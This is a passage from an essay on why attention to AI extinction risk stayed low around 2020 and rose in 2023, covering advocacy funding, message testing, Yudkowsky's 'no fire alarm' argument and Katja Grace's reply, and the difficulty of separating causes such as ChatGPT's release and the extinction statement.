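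Freethink describes a well-funded network, backed by billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, that promoted fear of AI. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute alone received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars. But before 2023 donors paid mostly for research, careers and quiet policy work, which can influence a government strategy without voters hearing about it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the movement for sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition.

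A coalition might have needed a different message. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did move both the public and policy, which the researchers explain by noting that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities.

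These habits of mind have not changed since 2020, so they can't explain why the share of Americans who think of AI as a possible cause of extinction has grown every year. They are more useful for explaining why so few of those people have done anything about the risk.

### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (October 2017) that people were waiting for a signal that would never come. He started from an experiment published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Among students sitting alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had been just as likely to report it, at least one would have done so in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³ = 0.984), but someone reported it in only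 three groups out of eight. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the student reported it 10 percent of the time.

Yudkowsky concluded that people in a group stay put when smoke comes under a door because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than the smoke, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

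Yudkowsky argued that AGI would give only ambiguous signs of its approach. Skeptics can always say that a new achievement turned out to be easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion. Experts also cannot reliably foresee breakthroughs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He suspected that they were confident about the next few decades without having a model of how AI would progress.

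Katja Grace disagreed in *Beyond fire alarms* (September 2021). She pointed out that fire alarms often don't work either. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a person sitting among actors stayed even though an alarm was ringing. People had come to worry about the ozone hole and climate change without any single alarm, as evidence built up and a few people risked embarrassment early. She expected concern about AI to grow the same way. One reader objected that the world's response to Covid-19 showed how badly this gradual process can go.

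Yudkowsky was half right about what followed. He had written that there would never be a time before the end when people could call AGI imminent "without fear of looking stupid or frightened", but by the summer of 2023, company heads and eminent scientists were discussing extinction in public, and a prime minister was planning a summit on AI safety. He had also mocked skeptics for waiting until a machine seemed smart in conversation, which he treated as much the same as waiting for AGI itself. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation to millions of people and was not AGI. But he was right that the signs of approaching AGI would stay open to dispute. ChatGPT didn't settle how close AGI was, and three years later an American president could still call the danger a hoax.

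The gradual process Grace describes fits public opinion better than it fits the press. Each year more people named AI as a possible cause of extinction, while newspaper coverage changed within months.

The argument explains 2020 only if people were hiding their fears from one another. That seems plausible for reporters and officials, who kept apologizing for sounding like science fiction. It is less plausible for language researchers, who had a fairly accurate idea of one another's views on AGI.

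### Whether low attention was reasonable

It is also possible that the lack of attention needs no special explanation. Public attention is limited, and a pandemic was killing millions of people. Most researchers expected advanced AI to be decades away, the field had a long record of broken promises, and text written by the best systems of 2020 became incoherent after a few paragraphs. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that the space industry has no alarm for an alien invasion either. A participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* warned against hindsight, since only one of the many futures people could have prepared for in 2020 happened.

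Voters in 2020 had little use for daily news about superintelligence, so their inattention was reasonable, and newspapers had a fair excuse too. Governments had a weaker one, because their job includes watching for unlikely disasters. The 2016 survey that put a 50 percent chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2061 also put a 10 percent chance on it by 2025. An official who looked only at the later date would have thought there was plenty of time, but a 10 percent chance within a decade was reason enough to pay a few people to keep watch. *Future Proof* had estimated that this would cost Britain about £2 million a year, and the government could have done it without any press coverage.

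### Explanations that cannot be told apart

Too much changed at once to say exactly why attention rose. Between November 2022 and May 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then the more capable GPT-4 to the public, thousands of people signed a letter asking for a pause, Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and company heads signed a warning about extinction. The World Health Organization also declared the Covid-19 emergency over in May 2023. The timing fits explanations based on public access, better models or experts' greater willingness to speak out.

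ChatGPT came out before the extinction statement, which is some evidence that it was the main cause of the attention. But nobody knows how the press would have treated the statement without ChatGPT, or how long the excitement about a chatbot would have lasted if famous scientists had not said they were afraid of what came next. The muted response to the 2015 open letter suggests that signatures alone were not enough to draw attention, though that letter was also much milder.

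It is just as hard to tell whether newspapers printed little about extinction because worried people stayed silent or because editors were indifferent. Editors who receive few articles on the subject will print few, but researchers will also submit few if they expect editors to be uninterested. A record of the articles that newspapers rejected would help. The Observatory advised other campaigners to submit an article and, if necessary, try again. Dutch editors had therefore presumably rejected some, but the Observatory did not publish how many.
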